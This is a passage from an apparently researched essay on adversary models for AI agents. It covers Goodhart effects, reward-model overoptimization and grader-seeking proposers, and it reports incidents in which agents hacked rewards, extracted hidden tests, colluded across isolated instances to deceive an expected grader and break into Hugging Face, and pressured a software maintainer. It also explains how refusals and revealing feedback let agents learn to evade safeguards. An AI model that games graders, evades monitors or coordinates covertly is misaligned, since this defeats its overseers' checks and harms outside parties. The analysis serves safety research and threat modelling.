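Their simplest result uses a protocol that is fully secure while most participants are honest and still gives correct results otherwise. Suppose there are ten participants, each costing 3 to corrupt, and their private data is worth 14. Corrupting fewer than five costs money and gains the attacker nothing. Corrupting five or more costs at least 15 and gains at most 14. The attacker therefore does best by corrupting no one, although nothing limits how many participants it could corrupt. But if learning the private data and falsifying the results are each worth more than 15, then for some computations no protocol can remove the incentive to attack.

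A designer who can't remove an incentive can still reduce it. Suppose a protocol has two participants, either kind of breach is worth 10 to the attacker, and corrupting a participant costs 3. An attacker who knows which participant gets the result first can corrupt that one and make 7. If the protocol chooses the order at random, the attacker makes at most $10/2-3=2$ on average. Garay and colleagues note that nearly all their results need only bounds on what the attacker values, not exact figures.

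Assumptions about an adversary's incentives can make much stronger results possible. *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, by Groce, Katz and colleagues, shows that for natural kinds of adversary aims, agreement can be reached even when half or more of the parties are corrupt. The general hope behind this research, as stated in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), is that rational behaviour may be easier to handle than malicious behaviour.

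### Which party the agent resembles

An agent that wants only a high score is closest to BAR's rational machine. It is not altruistic, since it drops the backup when that pays, and it isn't malicious, because it puts no value on the damage. In the terms of Garay and colleagues' attacker, a breach is worth to the agent exactly the points it brings, and the cost is the attempts it uses up. If each attempt finds a gap with probability $p$, a gap is worth $g$ points and an attempt costs $c$ points in lost time, then searching pays only if

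$$p\,g>c .$$

With $g=20$ and $c=0.01$, a gap that turns up once in 10,000 attempts isn't worth looking for. The 20-character approval code is worth looking for when the error message counts the correct characters, because finding it then takes about 600 guesses, which use up 6 points. Stronger safeguards and less revealing feedback reduce $p$, while removing the incentive reduces $g$. Once $g$ is zero, $p$ no longer matters to an agent that searches only for points.

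The same holds for an agent that doesn't calculate anything and submits its best-scoring draft. If harmful actions that the safeguard approves are no more likely than other actions to score well, selecting for score doesn't raise the failure rate, and the yearly risk in the running example stays at or below 3.6 per cent.

But it doesn't fall to zero. A rational machine in the BAR model follows the protocol whenever deviating brings no gain, whereas an agent that drafts scripts at random sometimes drops the backup even with nothing to gain. No scoring rule prevents that, so a deployer with a 1 per cent target still has to reduce $P(F)$.

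BAR also assumes that rational machines expect a long-term benefit from membership, so the threat of exclusion deters them. But an agent that exists only for one job loses nothing from later exclusion unless the exclusion lowers its score. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational machines don't collude, and they class those that do as Byzantine. Copies of one agent that share notes and a common score would therefore count as Byzantine.

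### Searches that should not run

In AI alignment, the same idea appears as a rule about what to build. Yudkowsky, who also argues for the security mindset, thinks AI safety differs from computer security in that developers choose what their AI system searches for, while a security engineer can't choose the attacker. He concludes that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded. Even if the search finds nothing, they have wasted computing power and taken the risk that it would find something they hadn't thought of.

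Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposed a thought experiment called the Omni Test. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, only the AI's ignorance and weakness had been preventing harm, and its programmers should have written a different program.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, a page on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, describes two ways to avoid having to oppose a system. Its makers can give it aims in some domain that are good enough that they don't mind what it finds, or they can keep it from searching in that domain at all. Safeguards, which make a bad search return nothing, are a fallback for when both have failed. Yudkowsky compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though no plan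 should include a meltdown. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017) says designers should ask how to keep each safety measure from setting the agent against them. For an off switch, that means building an agent that doesn't mind the switch being pressed.

Two of Yudkowsky's examples involve no hostile party. The first is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It maximizes a reward signal that its programmers were supposed to control. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal than by pleasing the programmers. This would not be a malfunction, since all AIXI does is maximize the signal. In the second example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that a drive to compress its sensory data would lead an AI to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do far better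 by making devices that encrypt long runs of zeros and then reveal the key.

The maintenance agent fails the Omni Test. If it is scored only on running time, the best outcome is a job that does nothing and finishes at once. Requiring a verified backup before giving any score fixes that fault, but an omnipotent agent would still stop every other program on the machine to free the processor. Probably no short scoring rule would pass, so the test is more useful for finding what a score leaves out than for deciding whether to deploy an agent of limited ability.

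As a general rule, Yudkowsky's test is also too strict, because it rules out defences such as encryption that rely on an opponent's limited computing power. He wrote it for advanced AI, whose abilities nobody can bound in this way, but deployers of today's agents can still rely on computing limits.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that keeping harmful searches out is a major open problem, because useful searches contain harmful ones. A clever enough agent looking for any way to fetch coffee will also consider ways to avoid being switched off before it gets there. An agent looking for faster versions of the maintenance job will consider versions without the backup, unless the score or the choice of drafts already excludes them.

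### An agent that wants a good grade

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker developed the argument as it applies to systems with a learned grader. They criticize designs in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer's goal is a high grade. Such a proposer searches for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader is meant to measure. For example, a proposer that aims for a high grade on its plan for making diamonds is not aiming to make diamonds.

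Their illustration is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could get him to care about working hard, or about doing what she would judge to be working hard. At first he would behave the same way in either case. As he got cleverer, a son who cared about her judgement would notice its flaws. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans that involve him slightly higher, so the son would start spending his time around the gym teacher. A son who cared about working hard would have no reason to exploit the flaw.

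The mathematics behind this is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed, the winner's grade will on average be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations among five plans, 2.5 among 100 and 4.9 among a million. Turner accepts that the curse is mild for a person who weighs up a few ideas and sometimes misjudges one. It becomes severe when the system searches a huge space of plans and selects for the errors.

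Turner and Baker also expect the obvious repairs to fail. Even with a cleverer grader, the proposer would know how the grading works. A rule against suspicious plans would have to recognize every kind of suspicious plan, which amounts to specifying the goal completely. They doubt that a suitable base distribution and threshold exist for quantilization. They recommend an agent that wants the intended outcome itself, and they do not object to using a grader in training to teach it to want that.

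In the running example, such an agent would want last night's data to be recoverable, while the agent Turner and Baker warn against would want the backup checker to report success. If the checker looks only for a file with today's date, the second agent can create an empty one. A deployer can hardly tell the two apart, because wherever the checker is right, both agents run the backup and pass, so training that rewards a pass favours neither. Their argument is a good reason to prefer the first agent, but it doesn't supply a method for getting it or a test of whether one has succeeded.

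### Ability and incentive as separate ratings

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies the distinction to AI training methods. Most of these methods use a second learned system, a helper, to train or check the main one. FAR.AI rated the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper, and called the ratings subjective.

| Training or checking scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
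|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only to audit | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward and imitation have the same rating for ability, so their difference in risk comes entirely from the incentive. Reinforcement learning partly rewards exploiting the helper. Imitation rewards only matching the demonstrations, and the closest it comes to cheating is copying them too closely, which does little harm. A perfect imitator has a selection cap of 1 relative to the people it imitates, and fails as often as they do. FAR.AI notes that imitation gets no further than roughly human performance, and also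 sees some risk that training produces a system with its own goals.

In amplification, an imitator answers hard questions by putting simpler ones to copies of itself. Because the copies share its weaknesses, it is well placed to find questions that would make them fail, but it has every reason to avoid asking them. One bad answer could still spread through all the answers that depend on it.

The ratings are opinions from 2023 and have no experimental support. They illustrate that a single list of adversaries ordered by access omits how hard they pursue their goals, which can differ greatly between two systems with equal access.

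### How the safeguard gets into the score

FAR.AI rated the main system's incentive to exploit an auditing tool as medium, even though the tool gives the system no training signal. Developers can still create indirect pressure, for instance by using the tool to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. A system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might also try to pass a check that happens only once. A blocked task is a more ordinary source of pressure for a deployed agent.

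Suppose the safeguard refuses a command that the maintenance agent needs, which lowers the job's score from 80 to 60. The agent has no interest in harm, but it can now gain 20 points by getting past the safeguard, and it learns from the refusal which wording didn't work. If this happens three times a day, the agent has about 1,100 opportunities a year to behave exactly like a black-box adaptive adversary.

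The padded messages in Aiyer and colleagues' protocol suggest a remedy: ensure that a refusal doesn't lower the agent's score. The deployer could give every blocked job a fixed score of, say, 70. But an agent that expects 90 would still lose 20 points by accepting the refusal, and one that expects 50 on a difficult job would gain 20 by provoking one. To remove both incentives, the deployer would have to give the agent the score it would otherwise have got, which differs from job to job and is hard to know.

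Training on the safeguard's verdicts is worse. If developers penalize every harmful shortcut that the safeguard catches, those shortcuts become rarer and the log of refusals looks better each week. The harmful shortcuts that the safeguard approves, which make up the failure set, are not penalized and keep their speed advantage. If they begin at one in a million and each round of training doubles their odds against an honest job, the odds are about even after 20 rounds.

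Developers' choices exert far less pressure. If the firm trains ten versions of the agent and deploys the one with the fewest refusals, a version with a hidden bad habit becomes at most ten times more likely to be chosen. A firm that keeps the safeguard out of training and counts how often the safeguard's verdicts influence a decision can measure the leak. The incentive remains measurable but is not low, so the table rates it "medium".

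### Knowing what the agent wants

All these arguments need a correct account of the agent's aim. The BAR model counts a machine as rational only if it maximizes a known utility function. Aiyer and colleagues class a machine with some other, unknown utility function as Byzantine, along with broken and hostile machines. Even a harmless agent is Byzantine if its utility function is unknown, because the proof that a rational agent will follow the protocol depends on knowing that function.

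As in most of Garay and colleagues' results, a bound on what the agent gains by misbehaving may be enough. A deployer who thinks the agent gains 20 points by skipping the backup, but can't rule out 50, can set the penalty for a gain of 50. But a heavy penalty may lead the agent to decline useful work or hide what it did. If it copies yesterday's backup and changes the date, the check that caught half of all skipped backups may catch none. The detection probability therefore has to hold against whatever the agent tries. This again requires a guarantee over all strategies, though a much easier one to meet.

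Misjudging the kind of aim an agent has is more serious than misjudging the aim's size. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the deployer is wrong about what the agent wants, and suppose that nothing else prevents a failure in that case. If accidents contribute 0.5 per cent a year, the total yearly probability of failure stays within 1 per cent only if $\beta$ is below about half a per cent. Few people could claim that much confidence about a trained model, because they infer its aim from its behaviour in the cases they have observed.

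Aiyer and colleagues handled such misjudgements by allowing for a minority of Byzantine machines. This is reasonable in a dormitory, because 500 students are unlikely to break their computers in the same way at the same time. A firm that runs a thousand copies of one agent can't assume that only a minority will be Byzantine. The copies have the same weights, so if the firm is wrong about the aim of one, it is probably wrong about all of them.

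## Whether the failures are extremal or adversarial Goodhart effects

Even when an agent wants only a high score, that score can diverge from what the deployer wants in different ways. The maintenance agent may try out faster versions of a job and happen on one that skips the backup, or it may work out that nobody checks for a backup and drop it deliberately. The loss is the same, but the two cases call for different adversary models. Alignment researchers discuss this difference in terms of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

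*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines four effects that Garrabrant had proposed earlier. In each, a regulator (anyone who sets a target) selects on a proxy because nobody can measure the true goal directly. The regressional effect is also called the optimizer's curse. For example, the job that scores fastest out of fifty will probably run a little slower than its score suggested. The causal effect comes from changing a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful scripts may tend to have long comments, but adding comments won't make a script careful. In the extremal effect, selection moves into a region where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial effect, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the link to break.

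### Selecting past the peak

Garrabrant illustrated the extremal effect with a sampling model. The proxy $M$ and the goal $V$ are correlated and normally distributed, but every point lies within a large circle, which represents the limits of what is possible. Somebody draws many points and keeps the one with the highest $M$. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of five standard deviations.

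| Points drawn | Typical proxy value of the winner | Average goal value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 5 | 0 |

Without the circle, the goal would keep rising at 0.8 times the proxy, and it would fall short of the proxy only through the regressional Goodhart effect. With the circle, the goal peaks at around 10,000 draws and then falls, because the point with the highest possible proxy value has a goal value of zero. A tester who had drawn only 1,000 points would have seen hardly any sign of the boundary.

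Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of the extremal effect. The regulator may have learned too simple a relationship from ordinary cases, such as a straight line where the true curve bends further out. Or the relationship itself may be different in the extreme region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low at wind speeds above those it was built for, so the damage at a given reading is worse than earlier readings would predict.

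### Different goals without malice

The adversarial effect doesn't require an agent that wants the proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into misalignment and "cobra effects". In the misalignment case, the agent has aims that the regulator doesn't know about or underestimates, and it acts knowing that the regulator will select on the proxy. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus a stray feature $X$. The agent favours cases in which $X$ is high and its own aim is well served. When the regulator later picks the cases with the highest proxy values, many of them have a high $X$ and so serve the agent's aim.

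In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the conflicting goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders had no interest in increasing the number of snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant model this by adding the regulator's proxy to the agent's existing goal. An agent scored on running time is close to a pure case, because the score is its only goal.

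By this definition, every failure of a score-seeking agent could count as adversarial, even one it finds by blind selection. Manheim and Garrabrant accept this overlap. In their "non-causal cobra effect", the regulator's incentive motivates an agent whose own selection produces an extremal or regressional effect.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also objects that this category is defined in terms of agents while the others are defined mostly in statistical terms, though the critic later accepted this mixture. The critic suggested splitting the category by how the incentives go wrong. In some cases the best-scoring outcome is bad. In others it is good, but small increases in the score lead away from it. For example, an agent learning to cross a room kept walking out of bounds because it was penalized less for ending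 the episode early than for staying in it. In a third group, deceiving the regulator is easier than achieving the goal. Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

If that is right, the adversarial label identifies who caused a failure but not how it happened, and a threat model has to specify how. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, instead call the effect adversarial when agents worsen the proxy by "intelligently manipulating it". On this reading, what matters is whether the agent chooses its actions based on how the safeguard works. This test is more useful to a deployer, because a guarantee over all strategies holds whatever the agent's goals are but depends heavily on what the agent knows.

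### Limits on selection and limits on knowledge

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that regressional and extremal effects are mistakes of over-optimization and should be avoidable. The proxy always contains noise, but people can limit how hard a system optimizes, update the proxy as they go, and check results by other means before moving far from familiar cases. He thinks causal mistakes are harder to avoid because inferring causes is difficult even for a careful system. He leaves adversarial effects for later work and calls them "arguably more important, but in very different ways".

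A toy example shows why his advice suits one kind of failure better than the other. Suppose the maintenance job should check 20 backup files against the originals, and the grader gives one point per log line containing the word "verified". An ordinary draft checks each file with probability one half and writes one such line per check, so its score is the number of files it checked. But one draft in 10,000 has a faulty loop that writes the line 1,000 times and checks no files. The agent knows nothing about the grader and submits the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts.

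| Drafts | Chance that a faulty loop wins | Average number of files checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 15.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.6 |

This is an extremal effect because one point per line is a perfect measure for ordinary drafts but useless inside the loop. How often the loop gets the highest score depends on the number of drafts. A deployer who limits the agent to ten drafts gets most of the benefit, with a one in 1,000 risk that the loop scores highest.

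If the same agent can see its scores, it can notice after a few submissions that each extra line adds a point, even when it checks no extra file. It can then write the line 1,000 times in one more draft. Its only goal is still to score points, but with a limit of ten drafts, seeing its scores raises its chance of failure from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

The selection cap still holds, but the agent now writes its drafts with the grader in mind. The deployer measured the base rate of one harmful draft in 10,000 on an agent that knew nothing about the grader, so that rate no longer applies. A cap and a measured base rate can therefore bound extremal failures, but they may not bound failures that come from knowledge of the grader, because that knowledge can make the measured rate wrong.

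The deployer can guard against the better-informed agent by remeasuring the base rate with the agent's knowledge included, and repeating this whenever the agent might have learned more. Alternatively, the deployer can use a safeguard that holds against every adaptive strategy, and against white-box strategies if the agent may read the grader's code. In the toy case, a separate program could compare the 20 files itself, and the agent would gain nothing by reading that program.

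### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, either by choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$ or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

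With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, they fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the best-of-$n$ formula the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to 60,000.

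They attribute much of the $\alpha$ term to the regressional effect and most of the $\beta$ term to the extremal one. If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Since it falls, there must be another cause, which they expect is mainly the proxy's failure on answers unlike its training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The $\beta$ term shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, which fits this explanation, although the curves alone can't prove it.

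A comparison of two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, also fits extremal Goodhart better than adversarial Goodhart. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. If the models had been working out the proxy's weaknesses, the larger one would probably have found them sooner.

But the experiment used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues called "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that the curves might break down for models that were. The experiment is good evidence that extremal failures occur and follow regular curves, but not that they are the only failures to expect from a current agent.

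Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how far selection can safely go for a given amount of training data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the training data contain $N$ comparisons and the selector has a divergence budget $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

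$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further selection can't improve the bound, whatever method trains the proxy.

The experiment increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log N$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although $\log N$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

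The formula implies that 500 times as much data justifies only about 6.2 more nats of divergence. For best-of-$n$, whose divergence is roughly $\log n-1$, the number of drafts can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. A deployer could use this to set a limit on drafts, but the limit would protect only against extremal and regressional failures. Aouad and colleagues drew all the answers from a fixed model before any selection, so no agent in their experiment could learn about the proxy.

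Results on stronger agents are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with a billion when trained directly on preferences. It also reports that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards, achieving higher proxy scores and lower true ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a critical transition as models scale, after which they learn more than isolated tricks. Gao and colleagues' result doesn't rule out such a transition, because two sizes of a 2022 model couldn't have shown one.

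The usual remedy for over-optimization is to retrain the proxy on fresh feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to 100, and the survey also reports diminishing gains. Retraining helps because it shifts the region where the proxy is accurate as the answers shift. It doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, which includes the regressional effect.

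### The shape of the errors

How far selection can go before it does harm also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The proxy can be written as $M=V+X$, where $X$ is the error. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it.

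A model can raise its average score by making an extreme error slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the model raises it to $10/t$, which adds about 10 or more to the average score. For $t=1{,}000$, this changes one answer in 100 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. For $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it changes one answer in 100,000 and produces a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of $t$. A selection cap closes this loophole, as it does for rare failures.

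By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a goal that has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence raises the average goal value without limit. They obtained similar results for raising the threshold in a system that accepts any answer whose proxy score is above it.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, which suggests light tails. They also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method adapted from attacks on chatbots. Using the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Both results are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of the goal and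 think that future reward models may well have heavy tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can be before the proxy stops being informative among the top candidates. The limit depends on how the goal and the errors are distributed. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law (one kind of heavy tail), selecting the best 14 per cent is about the limit for a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal. Safely selecting the best 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995. If goal and errors are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion, by the paper's rough rule.

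A Goodhart effect is weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it does harm. Errors that follow a power law can produce a strong effect, because an error known to exceed a large minimum probably exceeds it by a lot. A poor candidate needs a bigger error than a good one to get over a high threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among candidates above the threshold, a higher score is then a sign of a worse candidate.

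El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how much users' tastes would shift toward what they had been shown. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal.

Their theorems mostly assume that the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, they found a benign effect, in which the correlation between goal and proxy among top candidates still goes to zero but the goal keeps rising with the proxy. They also constructed a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. In that case, the average goal among candidates with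 a proxy above $m$ falls roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. At $m=10\eta$ this gives about one hundredth for $b=3$ and one ten-thousandth for $b=5$, so the lighter tail makes the outcome worse.

A deployer therefore needs to know both how large a proxy's rare errors are and whether they fall on harmful actions. An agent that models the grader makes both problems worse because it looks for errors instead of meeting them at random. In the toy example, the agent turned a one-in-10,000 error into its normal output. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave settings with adversarial players to future work.

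### Whether the effects come in order

Demski and Garrabrant claim that the four effects appear in roughly this order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They add that adversarial effects are particularly hard to see early. An agent that wants to manipulate the proxy has a reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary produced by the system's own search won't exist until the search is strong enough. If the order holds, a deployer who keeps optimization low could ignore adversarial effects and rely on a cap.

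The sampling model and the toy example fit the first part of this order. Noise affects even the best of two drafts, while the boundary and the faulty loop matter only after many draws. However, the extremal effect has no starting point in Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve, because the $\beta$ term is present at every distance and gradually overtakes the other term.

The claim that adversarial effects come last is weaker, because optimization power includes both how many options the agent tries and how well it understands the measure. The cobra breeders did not need a large search because they knew what the authorities paid for. In the toy example, an agent that had seen how the grader counts lines failed within ten drafts, while one that selected blindly took thousands.

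The checker experiments by Zeng and colleagues separate extremal from adversarial effects. With the same model and the same number of attempts, access to the separated checkers' source code roughly tripled the success rate. The model was told to cheat in those attempts, so they show what the knowledge makes possible but not how often an agent that only wants a good score would use it.

If optimization power includes the ability to model the grader, the order is probably right. In that case, though, a deployer can't keep optimization power low just by limiting drafts, and would also have to limit what the agent can read and what its feedback reveals. Demski and Garrabrant warn against assuming that solving some of the four Goodhart effects solves the rest.

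## What access, feedback and effort recorded agents had

Zeng and colleagues instructed the model to cheat in their checker experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, has recorded what agents do without such an instruction. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) deals mainly with OpenAI's o3 on two collections of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. On HCAST, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it did so every time. On the RE-Bench tasks, o3 could read the entire scoring function.

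If reading the safeguard's code raised the failure rate in the running example by the same factor of 43, the yearly risk would go from 3.6 to 79 per cent. But that factor doesn't measure the effect of access alone. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, that they used different software around the model, and that seeing the scoring code may have prompted the model to think of bypassing it. The search for cheating also differed. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious transcripts for people to check. On RE-Bench, people looked into unusually high scores and then examined every run in three groups of tasks, which turned up far more cases than the high scores had. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from closer inspection of the RE-Bench runs.

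### What the agents could read and reach

A deployer who used o3's cheating rate on HCAST to predict its rate on RE-Bench would have been badly wrong. The agent knew the RE-Bench scorer's code, so only a white-box guarantee for the scorer would have covered these runs.

Hiding the scoring code is an alternative, but the agent may uncover it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A query budget gives little protection when a single response can contain the tests. The hidden tests also needed a white-box guarantee, or a scorer that no submission could cause to reveal them.

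The cheating also made it hard to measure how capable the model was. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A deployer who wants a guarantee to cover only what an agent can do in a given time would therefore first have to decide which of the agent's methods to count.

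The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

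Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret string. The agents read the research paper that describes the test. Within hours, some of them had found a way to produce the correct string for any of their tasks without solving it. But they had also concluded from the paper that a model would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings. They spent days trying to find out how to deceive the grader they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

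The agents knew much more about safeguards made of ordinary software than about learned graders. An agent that can open files and look up documentation is close to a white-box adversary for ordinary software, because it can read the code, or the manual of a widely used product, and work out what the program will do. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software. A learned grader is usually a black box, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights that the agent can't see and couldn't easily interpret. The ExploitGym agents couldn't even establish whether they had a learned grader. But if the grader has published weights, or is a copy of the agent itself, the agent can privately test its answers on the grader.

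For software that makes no random choices and keeps no secrets, the three adversary models require the same guarantee, although an agent that can read the code will probably find a gap sooner. For software that does keep secrets, the models require different guarantees. The agents in the July incident ended up with credentials that nobody had meant them to have, and a guarantee that depends on such secrets staying secret does not cover an agent that has them.

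In another incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools. It ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

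AISI's network controls let all this through, so the failure set included every harmful action that the agents could take over the internet. Even the oblivious guarantee fails in that case. Allowing only a short list of network addresses would have met the white-box standard for everything off the list, and AISI is now building finer controls of this kind. The list would still leave a gap if a permitted site that supplies tools also lets visitors post code or messages. Closing that gap requires restricting actions as well as addresses.

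### Many agents, one query budget

ExploitGym gave its agents hardly any feedback on their answers. Each run ended after one submission, so the agent couldn't learn from the result. Relative to the scorer, each agent was in effect an oblivious adversary with a single attempt.

That changed when about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents risked or gave up their chance of success to test how the scorer or the test environment would respond, and arranged for the group to get the findings after their runs ended. Together, the agents acted as a single black-box adaptive adversary with up to 1,200 submissions.

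If the scorer had returned exact scores on 10,000 hidden tests, 1,200 submissions made independently would have had an error of about 0.03, ignoring constants. If the agents had shared their scores and built on them, the error could have reached about 0.35. A limit of one submission per agent would look strict but do almost nothing to prevent this. The agents learned little about the scorer this way because most of their experiments failed, but a guarantee would still have had to be based on their combined submissions.

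Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A test that used one searcher to stand in for the group would therefore have underestimated the risk. Individual agents forgetting what they had learned wouldn't have reduced the risk either, because they could leave notes for others. One agent whose budget was running low wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. The group therefore resembled Zrnic and Hardt's fully adaptive analyst, who never forgets, even though its members came and went.

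More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined it. The BAR backup service tolerates arbitrary behaviour from at most about a third of its machines, and a group like this would have exceeded that limit almost as soon as the attack began.

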